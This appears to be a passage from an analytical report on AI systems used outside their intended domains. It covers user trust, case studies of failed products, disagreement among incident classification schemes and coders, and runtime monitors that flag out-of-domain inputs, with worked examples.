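After ten hot days, the overall success rate is still 97.7 percent. It takes 168 hot days to fall to 85 percent, the point at which users would go back to forecasting by hand. A longer good record would delay that change further, so that after 3,000 good days at the same success rate, it would take 1,680 hot days.

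A correct long-run average doesn't solve the problem. The next table compares three policies over 1,000 days, of which 50 fall outside the domain.

| Policy | Expected bad forecasts, 950 days inside | Expected bad forecasts, 50 days outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the forecaster | 9.5 | 20 | 29.5 |
| Always forecast by hand | 142.5 | 7.5 | 150 |
| Forecaster inside, by hand outside | 9.5 | 7.5 | 17 |

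The forecaster is right on about 97 percent of days. Staff who expect it to be right 97 percent of the time are calibrated over the long run, and always using it is far better than never using it. But two thirds of the bad forecasts come from 5 percent of days. The staff's trust lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity, because it is based on the long-term record and doesn't change with the forecaster's reliability from day to day.

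Staff who know a boundary exists can learn much faster, even if they don't know where it is. Suppose they think there is a 5 percent chance that conditions have left the domain, or odds of 1 to 19. A bad forecast is 40 times as likely outside the domain as inside (40 percent against 1 percent), so by Bayes' rule a single bad forecast raises the odds to 40 to 19, or about 68 percent. If hot weather tends to last, they should forecast by hand the next day. If somebody had told them the limit was 40 °C, they could have checked the temperature instead.

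Why people trust a system matters as much as how much they trust it. Lee and See distinguish trust based on a system's performance, on the process by which it works, and on its purpose, which includes whether people are using it as its designers intended. Users cannot learn about a boundary from past performance if the system has not crossed it yet. They can learn about it from information on process and purpose, but only if the designers pass that information on.

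Employers also should not simply hire suspicious people. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of failures when the automation's reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances, but say this needs further study.

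### Products that fail at their stated job

The load forecaster deserves trust on most days, but Raji and colleagues argue that people assume AI products are this reliable without evidence. They call this the functionality assumption. They studied 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, taken from a public collection of AI incidents, in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm.

Critics of AI are as ready as salespeople to assume that it works. Auditors of hiring software, for example, mainly check whether it selects people from different groups at similar rates. They rarely check whether its scores are related to how well people do the job, so a program that picked applicants at random could pass.

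Some products are built for tasks that no product could do. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face. Raji and colleagues see no plausible connection between faces and criminality, apart from bias in deciding whom to call a criminal. Such a product would not work in any domain, even if its lighting, cameras and users were restricted.

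Raji and colleagues argue that predicting crime is impossible for a more practical reason. Crime has a fairly clear definition, but nobody has an accurate record of when and where it happens, because victims report some crimes more than others and police find more crime where they patrol. This argument is easier to dispute, since records of some crimes may be good enough for some purposes. Raji and colleagues concede that such general arguments can rest on contested grounds and may need supporting evidence of particular failures.

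The British government's use of voice matching is evidence for this view. In 2014 the BBC found that some international students were having others sit their English tests. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the tests, used voice recognition to look for more cases. It classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable, which left only 3 percent free of suspicion. The Home Office began to cancel the visas of people whose tests ETS had classified as invalid, although it lacked the expertise to check the results and sought no expert opinion at that stage.

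Experts for the two sides later put the error rate anywhere from 1 to 30 percent. If those rates applied to the roughly 33,900 invalid tests, between about 340 and 10,200 of the findings were wrong. Appeals didn't settle the matter, because although 3,600 of the 12,500 people who appealed against their immigration decisions won, only a fraction of them won by disproving the allegation. ETS was using the software for its chosen purpose, on recordings from its own tests, so it is hard to see how the software could have been outside its intended domain. The officials' over-reliance also looks different from that of the forecaster's staff, who at least had 297 good days as grounds for trust.

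Idaho's 2011 attempt to calculate assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities failed in a similar way. After recipients sued, a court ordered the state to disclose its formula, and it emerged that the developers had thrown out two thirds of their records because of errors and nonsensical data. The staff who reviewed appeals were meant to correct mistakes, but according to one account they considered questioning the result "beyond my authority and my expertise". In Parasuraman and Riley's terms this is abuse, because the state gave its reviewers a job they had no means of doing.

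IBM's Watson is a more mixed case. Raji and colleagues accept that it may have been able to do specific helpful tasks, but IBM promoted it for a much larger domain, as a cure for the ills of health care in general. In one cancer project, the developers used data on synthetic patients instead of real ones, and the system made "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. In another, at the MD Anderson cancer centre, it was poor at extracting the timing of therapies from leukaemia patients' records. Doctors' notes are fragmented and often mix up these details. MD Anderson cancelled the work after spending $62 million. Raji and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to American health records, which exist largely for billing and are often incomplete, and they allow that a task can be impossible for one set of developers but possible for another.

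### The threshold that Amazon promoted

Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, shows how a seller can describe the same product's domain in two ways. Rekognition scores how similar two faces are and returns the photographs that score above a threshold. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared members of Congress with a database of police mugshots at the default threshold. Rekognition falsely matched 28 members, a disproportionate share of them people of colour. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95 or 99 percent. But its own blog posts and campaigns had used 80 or 85 percent, as Raji and colleagues report, and the advice to raise the threshold was in manuals that users did not read. At least one police client said it did not know it had to change the default.

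A threshold can suit one use and fail in another because of the size of the database. Suppose that two different people's photographs pass the threshold with probability p, and that comparisons are independent. A search through N photographs then produces at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each comparison has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match, a company that searches 200 staff photographs gets a false match in about 0.2 percent of searches, while a police force that searches 50,000 custody photographs gets one in about 39 percent. A stricter threshold that reduced the chance per comparison to 1 in 10 million would lower the police figure to 0.5 percent, but the system would also miss more true matches.

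Amazon could therefore argue that the ACLU had tested the product outside its intended domain. But Amazon's promotional campaigns had put the lower thresholds inside that domain under the EU's later definition of intended purpose, though that definition would not have applied to American police.

The label also affects which laws can help. It is hard to say in court when an algorithm is unfair, but a product that doesn't do what its seller claims resembles any other faulty product. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim without proving intent to deceive. Under American warranty law, a seller of goods who knows what the buyer wants them for, and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment, implicitly promises that the goods are fit for that purpose. These rules have much less force if the seller can persuade people that the buyer chose the wrong use.

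### Bad design and useful products

Blaming users can hide poor design. In one year, the Las Vegas police used pictures labelled "non-suitable" in their own records for almost half of their face searches. Raji and colleagues argue that the designers could have prevented such misuse with instructions, warnings or error messages, and that a system without them does not function properly. They also describe a smoke and carbon monoxide detector by Nest Labs that people could switch off with a wave of the hand. The company recalled it in 2014 after finding in its own tests that the sensor could also switch the alarm off by accident, a problem not well solved by asking users to be more careful.

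The crew of Flight 447 deserve the same consideration. The aircraft's stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed became so low that the computers rejected the readings. When a co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning sounded again. The crew made serious mistakes, but blaming them alone ignores how the alarm behaved.

Human-factors researchers would mostly agree. Bainbridge names designers' errors as a major source of operating problems, and Parasuraman and Riley's term *abuse* applies to designers and managers. So this objection counts against a cruder view convenient to companies, such as Tesla's defence of leaving Autopilot's limits to the driver. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, classifies 202 incidents and traces widespread harm to poor organisational decisions and failures to comply with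 the law. It also finds that developers and the organisations that adopt AI rarely report incidents. But its cases concern privacy and ethics, so they are weaker evidence about a load forecaster or a trading program.

Another objection to the industry's critics is that some systems fail outside their limits but are useful within them. Ariane 4 flew with the inertial reference system that destroyed Ariane 5. The Patriot's clock error hardly mattered in the first few hours after a restart. Saying that these products never worked would be false and would point engineers to the wrong remedy, since both needed limits on their use more than they needed replacing. Raji and colleagues also chose their 283 cases because the technology had failed, so the cases show that broken products reach the market but not what share of products are broken.

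They also admit that they have no exact definition of a product that works. Fitness for its intended use is not enough, because some intended uses are impossible. A product can match its seller's claims and still not solve the buyer's problem. Meeting everyone's expectations is too broad a test, because it would include most of the ethics of AI.

Even without a definition, a buyer can ask for results from inside the stated domain. A seller who blames unusual conditions for a failure needs to show that the product worked in normal ones. The forecaster's owners could point to good forecasts on 297 of 300 days, so a bad forecast at 42 °C would look like a failure outside the system's domain. The Home Office had no comparable record for voice matching when it began to cancel visas.

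## Whether classification schemes agree on what went wrong

Under one standard definition, a system cannot fail outside its intended domain. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (1995) defined failure as a system's inability to perform its expected function "for a specified time under specified environmental conditions", and *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) adopted her definition for AI. The forecaster's ODD stops at 40 °C, so its bad forecast at 42 °C would not count as a failure. Nor would the Patriot's inability to track a Scud after 100 hours, since its designers expected a battery to move every few hours. The definition cannot settle cases where nobody specified any conditions. For example, American police have no rules on which pictures they may submit to a face search, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public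 collection of reports about harm involving AI.

Scott and Yampolskiy do not keep to the definition themselves. They list Chinese software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre on social media as a failure. They acknowledge that the software does exactly what its owners intend, but count it because many Western observers would consider the result harmful.

Incident databases also define incidents by harm. The AI Incident Database covers any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The OECD requires actual harm for an incident and calls potential harm a hazard. If the bad forecast caused a blackout, it would be an incident under both definitions, but if an operator noticed the error just in time, it would be an incident only under the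 first. Neither definition requires anyone to decide whether 42 °C was inside the forecaster's domain.

### What the schemes sort by

After editors accept an event as an incident, someone has to classify what went wrong. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides classification schemes into those that sort incidents by cause and those that sort them by harm. But a cause can be a stage of a project, a technical mechanism or a person, so schemes that sort by cause can still classify the forecast at 42 °C differently.

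Several schemes sort failures by where the fault entered. In 1994 the computer scientist Peter Neumann listed ten sources of computer-related risk, which Scott and Yampolskiy reprint. They include omissions in the requirements, design flaws, program bugs, inadvertent mistakes in use, deliberate misuse, natural causes and faulty upgrades. The forecaster's missing temperature check is an omission in the requirements, and running it on the hot day is a mistake in use, so the incident fits two of Neumann's categories. Avižienis and colleagues use three broad, overlapping groups. Development faults enter while people build or modify a system, physical faults affect hardware, and interaction faults come from outside during use. In this scheme, using the forecaster in extreme heat is an interaction fault, and the missing check that let this use cause harm is a development fault.

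Scott and Yampolskiy found Neumann's list too broad in some respects and too narrow in others, and replaced it with codes on four dimensions:

- *Consequences* may be physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, and may fall on individuals, corporations or communities.
- *Agency* is accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious. A negligent failure is one that nobody foresaw but somebody could have.
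- *Preventability* has four grades, from trivially preventable to unpreventable.
- *Lifecycle stage* runs from the original concept through design, development, testing and operation to decommissioning.

An incident can have several codes on one dimension. The hot-day forecast would probably be coded as negligent, trivially preventable, and a failure of both design and operation. None of these codes indicates that the system had left its domain. Scott and Yampolskiy also concede that judgments of agency and preventability are unavoidably subjective.

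Raji and colleagues sorted their 283 cases into impossible tasks, engineering failures, post-deployment failures and communication failures. The forecast fits three of these categories. It is a post-deployment failure if the model was not robust to heat, an engineering failure if the lack of a cut-off counts as a missing safety feature, and a communication failure if the seller promised good forecasts in any weather. These readings correspond to three of the views about where the fault lies (the learned model, the unenforced boundary and the people who sell the system), but the scheme does not provide a way to choose between them.

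The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) classifies incidents by technical mechanism. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) have annotators record the system's purpose, then the technology it used, then why it failed. The hot-day forecast would probably be a "generalization failure". Because GMF covers only technical causes, it would have no label for an operator who knew the limit and ignored it. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge a tension between this restriction and their database, which also includes incidents in which nothing technical went wrong.

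Other schemes account more for the part people play in failures. In *How Does AI Fail Us?*, Zhan, Sun and Miranda (2023) derived six modes of failure from 466 incidents reported between 2013 and 2023: artifact malfunction, artifact misuse, algorithmic bias, agency oversight, situational unresponsiveness and value misalignment. Judging by the names, the forecast could count as artifact misuse by the utility or situational unresponsiveness by the program.

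Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built two taxonomies for their AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from published work. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines both. The causal taxonomy records whether the main cause was an AI, a human or something else, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, with subdomains such as "lack of capability or robustness" and "overreliance and unsafe use". The forecast belongs in the first of these subdomains if the AI was the main cause and in the second if a human was, and people disagree about which it was.

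None of these seven schemes has a category reserved for use outside the intended domain. A researcher therefore can't count out-of-scope failures by searching a database for one label, and would have to reread the incident reports.

### Three incidents under five schemes

The table below classifies the Epic sepsis model, the Flash Crash and the Las Vegas police searches that used pictures the police considered unsuitable. A dagger marks an illustrative label, worked out from a scheme's definitions. The other labels are published. The MIT labels were assigned by a machine and come from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 123* for the sepsis model and *Incident 28* for the Flash Crash. The GMF labels for the Flash Crash come from a test copy of *Incident 28*.

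| Scheme | Sepsis model | Flash Crash | Face search with an unsuitable photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | Development fault† | Interaction fault† | Interaction fault† |
| Scott and Yampolskiy | Physical harm to individuals; negligent; preventable with some difficulty; testing† | Financial harm to individuals and corporations; accidental and malicious; preventable with great difficulty; design and testing | Emotional harm to individuals; negligent; trivially preventable; operation† |
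| Raji and colleagues | Engineering failure (implementation) | Post-deployment failure (unanticipated interactions)† | Post-deployment failure (unanticipated interactions) |
| Pittaras and McGregor (GMF) | Potential generalization failure† | Potential overfitting; potential gaming vulnerability | Potential generalization failure† |
| MIT repository | Lack of capability or robustness; AI; unintentional; post-deployment | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; AI; intentional; post-deployment | Overreliance and unsafe use; human; unintentional; post-deployment† |

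Only six of the fifteen entries are published labels, so the table shows how the schemes can diverge, not how often they do.

The disagreement over the sepsis model is about who should have caught the problem. Raji and colleagues call it an implementation failure because Epic's testing before release may have been insufficient. Under the MIT label, the AI is the main cause, although MIT's definitions attribute a poor choice of training data to humans. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Epic blamed the researchers for not calibrating the model for their own patients. This is a weak defence of the model's AUC of 0.63. Rescaling all the scores in the same way, or moving the alert threshold, might have changed which patients the model flagged, but it would not have changed their ranking, so the AUC would have stayed the same. Raising the AUC would have required refitting the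 model.

The evidence for calling it an out-of-scope failure is better. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. But she also reports that more than half of American hospitals use the model. The intended domain of a product sold that widely can hardly exclude hospitals with many cancer patients, unless its maker told buyers that it did.

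The Flash Crash has the strangest label, which lists an AI as the main cause of an intentional fraud. The alleged fraudster was a man, Navinder Sarao, and MIT's own definitions attribute malicious design and improper use to humans. The label may reflect the press coverage, because 13 of the 30 reports attached to the entry have headlines about Sarao or his arrest. His part in the crash is disputed. Scott and Yampolskiy code the crash as both accidental and malicious. The GMF annotators suggest overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely, as a potential failure. The mutual fund's program had no training data, but the annotators may have had other programs in mind.

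The accident theorists blame harmful interaction between programs, which fits none of the published labels. The closest is Raji and colleagues' "unanticipated interactions", but their examples concern people misusing a single system. Outside these schemes, Vecellio's *High Frequency Trading, Accident Investigation, and the 6 May 2010 Stock Market* applies an accident-investigation method designed for whole systems.

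Raji and colleagues file the police search under unanticipated interactions, but their label for missing safety features would fit equally well, since they also fault designers who build in no warnings. The machine label for similar cases, by contrast, is "unequal performance across groups". It was given to a case in the AI Incident Database involving several American police departments and to a wrongful arrest in Louisiana, *Incident 440*. That label may well be accurate, but it would lead a developer to collect pictures of more varied faces, whereas the Las Vegas label suggests rejecting unsuitable pictures.

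An incident record can leave it unclear even whether anyone was harmed. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports three cases of misidentification and wrongful arrest, but the explanation of the incident's label on the same page refers to "potential privacy and surveillance harms".

Sidhu and colleagues are less concerned about disagreement between schemes. They argue that conflicting definitions cause real friction because legal duties depend on them, but that several taxonomies can coexist if they answer different questions. This is true of a scheme for harms and a scheme for causes, since a hospital can record both that patients were at risk and that the model was badly tested. The argument is less convincing when two schemes are both meant to identify the main cause, and that cause is the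 software under one scheme and its user under the other.

### How often coders agree

Some disagreement arises within a single scheme, when two people apply the same definitions to the same incident and choose different labels. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of incidents on which the coders agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with more than two coders.

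*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative test. It classifies 1,331 reported incidents involving children and measures agreement between two coders on a random sample of 150. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. By convention, firm conclusions require more than 0.80, and 0.67 is the lowest value that supports even tentative ones. If, for example, chance alone would make the coders disagree on 80 percent of incidents, an alpha of 0.67 would mean they actually disagreed on about 26 percent.

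The coders had the most trouble distinguishing improper use from malicious use, and breaches of a setting's norms from breaches of governance rules. Both distinctions depend on what people did and what they were supposed to do, as does the distinction between use outside a domain and use within it. Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional.

Higher figures come from smaller tests. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a second annotator matched the author's labels on all 20 incidents, for a kappa of 1.00. But two people who disagree on 14 percent of incidents in the long run would still have about a 5 percent chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. With the paper's chance agreement of 0.21, that rate of disagreement would give a kappa of only

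(0.86 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.82.

The annotator was also not a complete outsider, since the paper cites the annotator's own work and discloses the relationship.

Better records may improve agreement. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers classified 156 failures in an AI service by root cause, using records of real production incidents rather than newspaper stories. On 31 incidents that they labelled twice, kappa was 0.89 (95 percent confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). However, they had only four categories and a rulebook they had already refined on a pilot sample, so the simpler task may explain the high agreement as much as the records do.

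When coders can attach as many tags as they like, researchers can measure agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two coders share by the number that either of them used. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) reports an average of 0.71 for three coders on five incidents, with the most disagreement about harm. Agreement between ChatGPT and the human coders was about 0.55. This is a reason for caution about machine-assigned labels, although the result comes from an older model and a different scheme.

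Many schemes have no published measure of agreement. Raji and colleagues divided their cases among themselves and settled the categories in meetings, and their description of this method includes no such measure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records about AI agents, flags cases in which the AI's causal role is debatable but reports no agreement statistics. Paeth and colleagues say that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators using a scheme for harms but did not remove it, in part because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to the work.

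### What press reports leave out

GMF annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it. In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras, McGregor and their colleagues annotated, 51 percent of the labels were "potential", although the annotators were researchers and engineers with doctoral-level expertise. They assigned an average of 1.2 goals and 3.8 technical causes per incident. Readers can nearly always learn from a news story what a system was for, but they usually have to infer why it failed.

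To fill gaps in an incident report, annotators look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal and consider the causes others assigned to them. This is sensible when the report contains no technical detail, but it lets an early mistake spread. Two annotators may also agree because both followed the same precedent.

Agreement can also hide real differences. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of two car crashes. In one, the car failed to detect that another vehicle was braking, and in the other, it misunderstood a stop sign. Coders with little information could record both as physical injury caused by distribution shift. They would agree, but an engineer would learn almost nothing from the label about what to repair.

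Incident records also contain simple factual errors. The AI Incident Database dates the Flash Crash to May 8, two days late. A fuller report would correct that, but Paeth and colleagues warn that some information no longer exists. Companies may not have kept logs of a system's inputs, and a customer may have modified the system. Even complete logs could not fully establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

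Coverage is also uneven. Of the 1,331 incidents that Jiao and colleagues studied, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. A researcher who used only the last would have had a very different sample. Records of near misses are particularly scarce because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, AI has no widely used system for reporting them. This gap matters for out-of-scope use because a system can run outside its domain many times before anyone is hurt.

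### What the databases contain

In 2024 the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents. Paeth and colleagues report that 188 had GMF labels and 214 had labels from a harm classification scheme developed at Georgetown University. By June 2026 the database's incident numbers had reached at least 1,390, according to a page in its *facial recognition systems* listing, though the highest number is not necessarily the total. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any one scheme to the whole database.

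The MIT labels have the widest coverage because a machine assigns them. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database showed them for 988 incidents.

| MIT label | Incidents | Share of 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause: AI | 699 | 71% |
| Main cause: human | 281 | 28% |
| Arose after deployment | 958 | 97% |
| Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | 20% |

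The timing label barely distinguishes between incidents, since 97 percent of them have the same value. It also seems to record when the harm appeared rather than when the fault arose. A machine-learning researcher would trace the sepsis model's fault to its training, but the failure is labeled post-deployment.

The figures for the main cause suggest that the machine is usually at fault. The domain of human-computer interaction, which includes over-reliance, and that of socioeconomic and environmental harm together account for at most 40 incidents, if each incident has one domain. Yet Jiao and colleagues found that harm to children accompanied failures of deployment, governance and misuse more often than defects in a model. Both findings could be right, because the samples differ. Any report that cites either as the share of AI failures that are the machine's fault should also name the scheme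 that produced it.

GMF gives a more technical picture. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page in July 2026, generalization failure was the most common known failure, with 68 incidents, and was listed as a potential failure in another 24. This is the closest thing to a count of systems that met unfamiliar conditions. It probably includes failures within the intended domain, such as the load forecaster's on the Monday after the clocks go back, and omits cases where someone used a good prediction for the wrong decision.

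*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, sorts incidents by what people did afterwards. It used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract responses from 9,705 news articles in the three databases. About 6,900 articles mentioned at least one response. The model then assigned 23,994 labels from a list of 32, up to five per article. The study added nine of the 32 labels to an existing MIT list of remedies, covering responses such as withdrawing a product, suing its maker, paying compensation and denying responsibility.

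The researchers say their additions expand the original list by 67 percent, but this figure is the number of new labels assigned (9,629) divided by the number of old ones (14,365). The list itself grew by 39 percent, from 23 subcategories to 32. They checked 300 classified texts by hand and found that different prompts changed each category's share by only 1 to 3 percent. Individual articles may still have changed labels, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The study counts articles, so a famous incident counts more than an obscure one.

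Despite its title, the study does not establish which responses to failures work. It counts how often each response is reported, so it lists denial, a common response, alongside retraining and recalls. An article published in the week after a failure may report that a company apologised, withdrew a feature or promised more testing, but not whether the failure happened again.

### What would settle the dispute

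People who did not design the classification schemes should test them. Several could independently classify the same few hundred incidents under each of the main schemes. If agreement remained near 0.67, the categories would be too vague to support claims about which cause is most common.

The coders would also need more than press reports. An experiment could give half of them only the news coverage and the other half the full record, including the system's specification, test results, logs and user instructions. If the second group agreed more often, missing information would be the main problem. If both groups disagreed equally often, the coders would be disagreeing about responsibility, which more documents can't resolve. Mandatory reports could supply some of the records. In the template that Sidhu and colleagues describe, the European Commission first asks what went wrong and the likely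 cause, then asks for the root cause in a final report.

The best test of a scheme is whether its labels predict which remedy will work. A scheme could pass the other two tests and still be useless. For example, coders would agree almost perfectly if they sorted incidents by day of the week. Suppose investigators follow up 100 failures and find that retraining the model would have prevented a repeat in 45, restricting its use in 25, changing its connections to other systems in 15, and supervising its users better in 15. Someone who always recommended retraining would be right 45 times, so a scheme has practical value only if recommendations based on its labels are right more often than that.

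One case that Jiao and colleagues classify shows how a label can fail this test. A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues label this a robustness failure, which suggests improving the detector. But they also write that the model's error was ordinary, and that the outcome was severe because the procedure didn't require anyone to confirm the alert before the police responded. They recommend that institutions assess such consequences before installing a system.

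The test is hard to run because companies choose their own remedies and often apply several at once. Epic's new sepsis model, for example, came with local tuning. A hospital could separate the two effects by running the new model on the same past patients with and without tuning. If most of the improvement came from tuning, that would suggest the old model had been used outside the conditions it suited. If most of it remained without tuning, the fault would lie more in what the old model had learned. Researchers could run similar comparisons on a simulated power grid, where they can repeat the same failure and change one remedy at a time.

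## Whether a system can tell that it has left its domain

All these schemes classify failures after the event, but a utility would rather know on the day that its load forecaster has left its domain, so that the program can abstain or hand over to staff. At 42 °C the program can easily tell by comparing the temperature with the 40 °C limit in its ODD. Safety engineers prefer such checks because anyone can read the rule, test it and see why it raised an alarm. But a rule covers only conditions that somebody thought to list and a sensor can measure. Statistical researchers hope to catch the rest with programs that learn what ordinary inputs look like and flag any that differ, such as those on the day of an eclipse that no rule covers.

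Neither approach obviously helps with the error on the Monday after the clocks go back. A monitor would have to examine the model itself to catch it.

### Monitors of conditions, inputs and models

Dario and colleagues, who built the runway detector, classify runtime monitors by what they examine. An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with written limits, often using extra sensors. An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data. Both can work before the model runs. A model-scope monitor examines the model's internal values or output for signs that the answer is wrong.

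Machine-learning researchers usually call a method an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector even if it reads the model's internal values, as many well-known methods do. Dario and colleagues call such a method a model-scope monitor, because a strange internal value may come from a strange input or from the model misreading an ordinary one. They therefore judge such a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches.

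### The runway experiment

Their experiment used synthetic pictures from Google Earth Studio. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small model for detecting objects, on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways and tuned it on 1,458 pictures of five others. Pictures of the same runway are so alike that splitting them between the two sets would have made the model look better than it was. The test set had 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways, including some taken outside the ODD.

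The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's distance from the runway, two angles describing its approach path, and its roll, pitch and yaw. The written ODD also required clear daylight and good weather, but the dataset did not record the weather, so the monitor could not check it. The OOD monitor measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and number of edges. It rejected the picture if any of these was more extreme than nearly all the training values.

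For the model-scope monitor, the researchers recorded the network's last internal values for every correct detection in training. They clustered these sets of values and fitted a box around each cluster, with a minimum and maximum for each value. The monitor rejected any detection whose values fell outside all the boxes.

The model counted as wrong about a picture if it missed the runway or marked an area that did not closely match it. *Safety gain* is the share of all pictures that the model got wrong and the monitor rejected. *Residual hazard* is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor accepted, and *availability cost* is the share that the model got right and the monitor rejected. The last column can be calculated from the others.

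| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| ODD and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| OOD and model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
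| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The model got 20 percent of all pictures wrong, so rejecting pictures at random would also give 20 percent in the last column. The ODD and OOD monitors barely beat that, while the model-scope monitor did nearly twice as well. Together, the three monitors caught 48 percent of the errors but rejected 41 percent of the pictures. The error rate among the pictures they accepted was 17.7 percent, only slightly below the 20.2 percent for all pictures.

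Dario and colleagues note that combining monitors gives a safety gain close to the sum of their separate gains, and conclude that the monitors address different threats. This is weak evidence, because the same would be true of monitors that rejected pictures at random.

The model was wrong on 22 percent of the pictures outside the landing limits and 20 percent of those inside, so the ODD monitor's boundary had little to do with where the model worked. A safety engineer could still defend the monitor by arguing that its purpose is to keep the aircraft within assessed conditions, whether or not the model does well elsewhere.

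The researchers then corrupted the test pictures in five ways, each at three strengths, without changing the recorded position of the aircraft. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes, so they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows some of the results as shares of the model's wrong and right answers.

| Corruption | Model's error rate | OOD monitor rejects: wrong / right answers | Model-scope monitor rejects: wrong / right answers |
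|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28% | 85% / 80% | 23% / 12% |
| Fog, medium | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42% | 100% / 100% | 22% / 20% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Noise, large | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The OOD monitor recognised most of these corruptions but could not separate the pictures the model got wrong from those it got right. It largely missed the medium frosted blur, rejecting 19 percent of the pictures, the same share as before the corruption, even though the model's error rate nearly doubled. The model-scope monitor did worst under heavy noise, where it rejected nearly half of the right answers and almost none of the wrong ones. This monitor checks the values behind each detection, so it probably has nothing to check when noise hides the runway completely and the model detects nothing.

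Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted pictures because such pictures are rare. That is reasonable if the crew has another way to find the runway. But the researchers also say that such monitors still reject too many good answers to be used in safety-critical systems.

### How a detector scores an input

The runway monitors are simple. Most published detectors give each input a single score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Many begin with a classifier, a network that gives each class k a raw score z_k and converts the scores into probabilities:

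p(k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the highest of these probabilities,

s(x) = max_k p(k | x),

and raising an alarm when it is low. As Guérin and colleagues note, they tested it both on unfamiliar inputs and on the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

The conversion to probabilities discards the overall size of the raw scores. The *energy* score keeps it:

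E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

Suppose a classifier predicts whether demand will exceed a power station's capacity. On a typical day its raw scores for the two answers are 10 and 5, and on an odd day they are 6 and 1. The scores differ by 5 on both days, so the higher probability is 99.3 percent each time. The energy is about −10 on the typical day and about −6 on the odd one. An energy detector raises an alarm when the energy is high, so it can distinguish the two days.

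Other detectors use the network's *features*, the internal values from which it calculates the raw scores. Let e(x) be the features of input x, μ_c the average features of class c in training, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class is

d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

To see the effect of Σ, take a single class with two features, temperature and demand on summer days, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and suppose their correlation is 0.9. A day two standard deviations above average on both has a squared distance of 4.2. A day two above on temperature and two below on demand has a squared distance of 80. The temperature and the demand are each only moderately unusual alone, but hot days with low demand hardly ever occur in the records, though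 a lockdown that closes air-conditioned offices could produce one.

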